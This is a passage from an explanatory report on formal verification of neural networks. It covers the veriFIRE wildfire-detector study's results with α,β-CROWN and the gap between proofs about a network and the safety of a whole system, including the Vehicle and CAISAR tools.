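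Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, turned this into queries. Isac's tutorial on Marabou lists the study as an example of verification in practice, but Refaeli and colleagues used another verifier, α,β-CROWN. The network has 92,481 parameters and takes two infrared images of 25 × 25 pixels. They added a layer in front of the network that takes the fire's intensity as a single number and adds a fire of that intensity to a fixed background, so the query has one input instead of 1,250.

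The verifier settled each of the 2,011 queries within five minutes. In 56% of them, it proved that making the fire up to twice as strong never lowers the score below its original value. In the other 44%, it found an intensity that does lower the score. A lower score does not necessarily mean a missed fire, since it may still be high enough to trigger an alarm.

A second property, which required the system to detect a fire for every permitted combination of position, brightness and sensor blur, was much harder to verify. Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the blur, much as Wu, Tagomori and colleagues had done for fog. The verifier proved 548 cases, found counterexamples in 212 and ran out of time on 1,251, even with four hours and a GPU per case. In tests, the blur network's errors were smaller than the sensor's noise, but its accuracy has not been formally verified.

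Refaeli and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the detector is in use. They write that its networks are already deployed in the operational system, but also that Elbit is considering the system for use on aircraft. They say verification is not yet part of the standard development process. None of these studies documents a company relying on Marabou to approve a system in service.

### From a network to a system

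Even a complete proof about a network leaves much of the surrounding system unchecked. The system is safe only if the relevant real situations also produce inputs within the range the proof covers, and the outputs the proof allows lead to safe behaviour.

In the wildfire detector, for instance, a first network picks out suspicious parts of the image and passes them to a second, which Refaeli and colleagues verified. If the first network overlooks a fire, the second never receives it, so no proof about the second can help detect that fire. The robot study assumes that every turn is exactly 30°. If the wheels slip, the sensor readings no longer shift by one place, and a proof that the robot never circles endlessly may not apply.

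Users can also make mistakes when converting a real problem into the network's numbers. The robot's controller receives all its inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, so a 30° turn appears as a change of 1/12 in the angle to the target. If a user gets the scaling wrong, Marabou may give a valid proof of a different property from the one the user intended.

*Vehicle*, a specification language, lets users state properties in terms of the original problem. It is also meant to connect network verifiers with theorem provers such as Agda, which can reason about a whole system but are poor at analyzing neural networks. Wu and colleagues (2024) report that Vehicle uses Marabou by default because Marabou accepts a wider range of constraints than more specialized verifiers.

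CAISAR (2024), a platform for checking the safety and robustness of AI systems, added support for Marabou 2.0 in June 2024. Its collision-avoidance example states the conversion between physical units and the network's scale, so readers can check it. CAISAR can combine several networks and parts of a specification into one ONNX file. Neither CAISAR nor Marabou can establish by itself that a sensor is accurate or that a robot turns by the intended angle, so engineers have to support those assumptions with other evidence.
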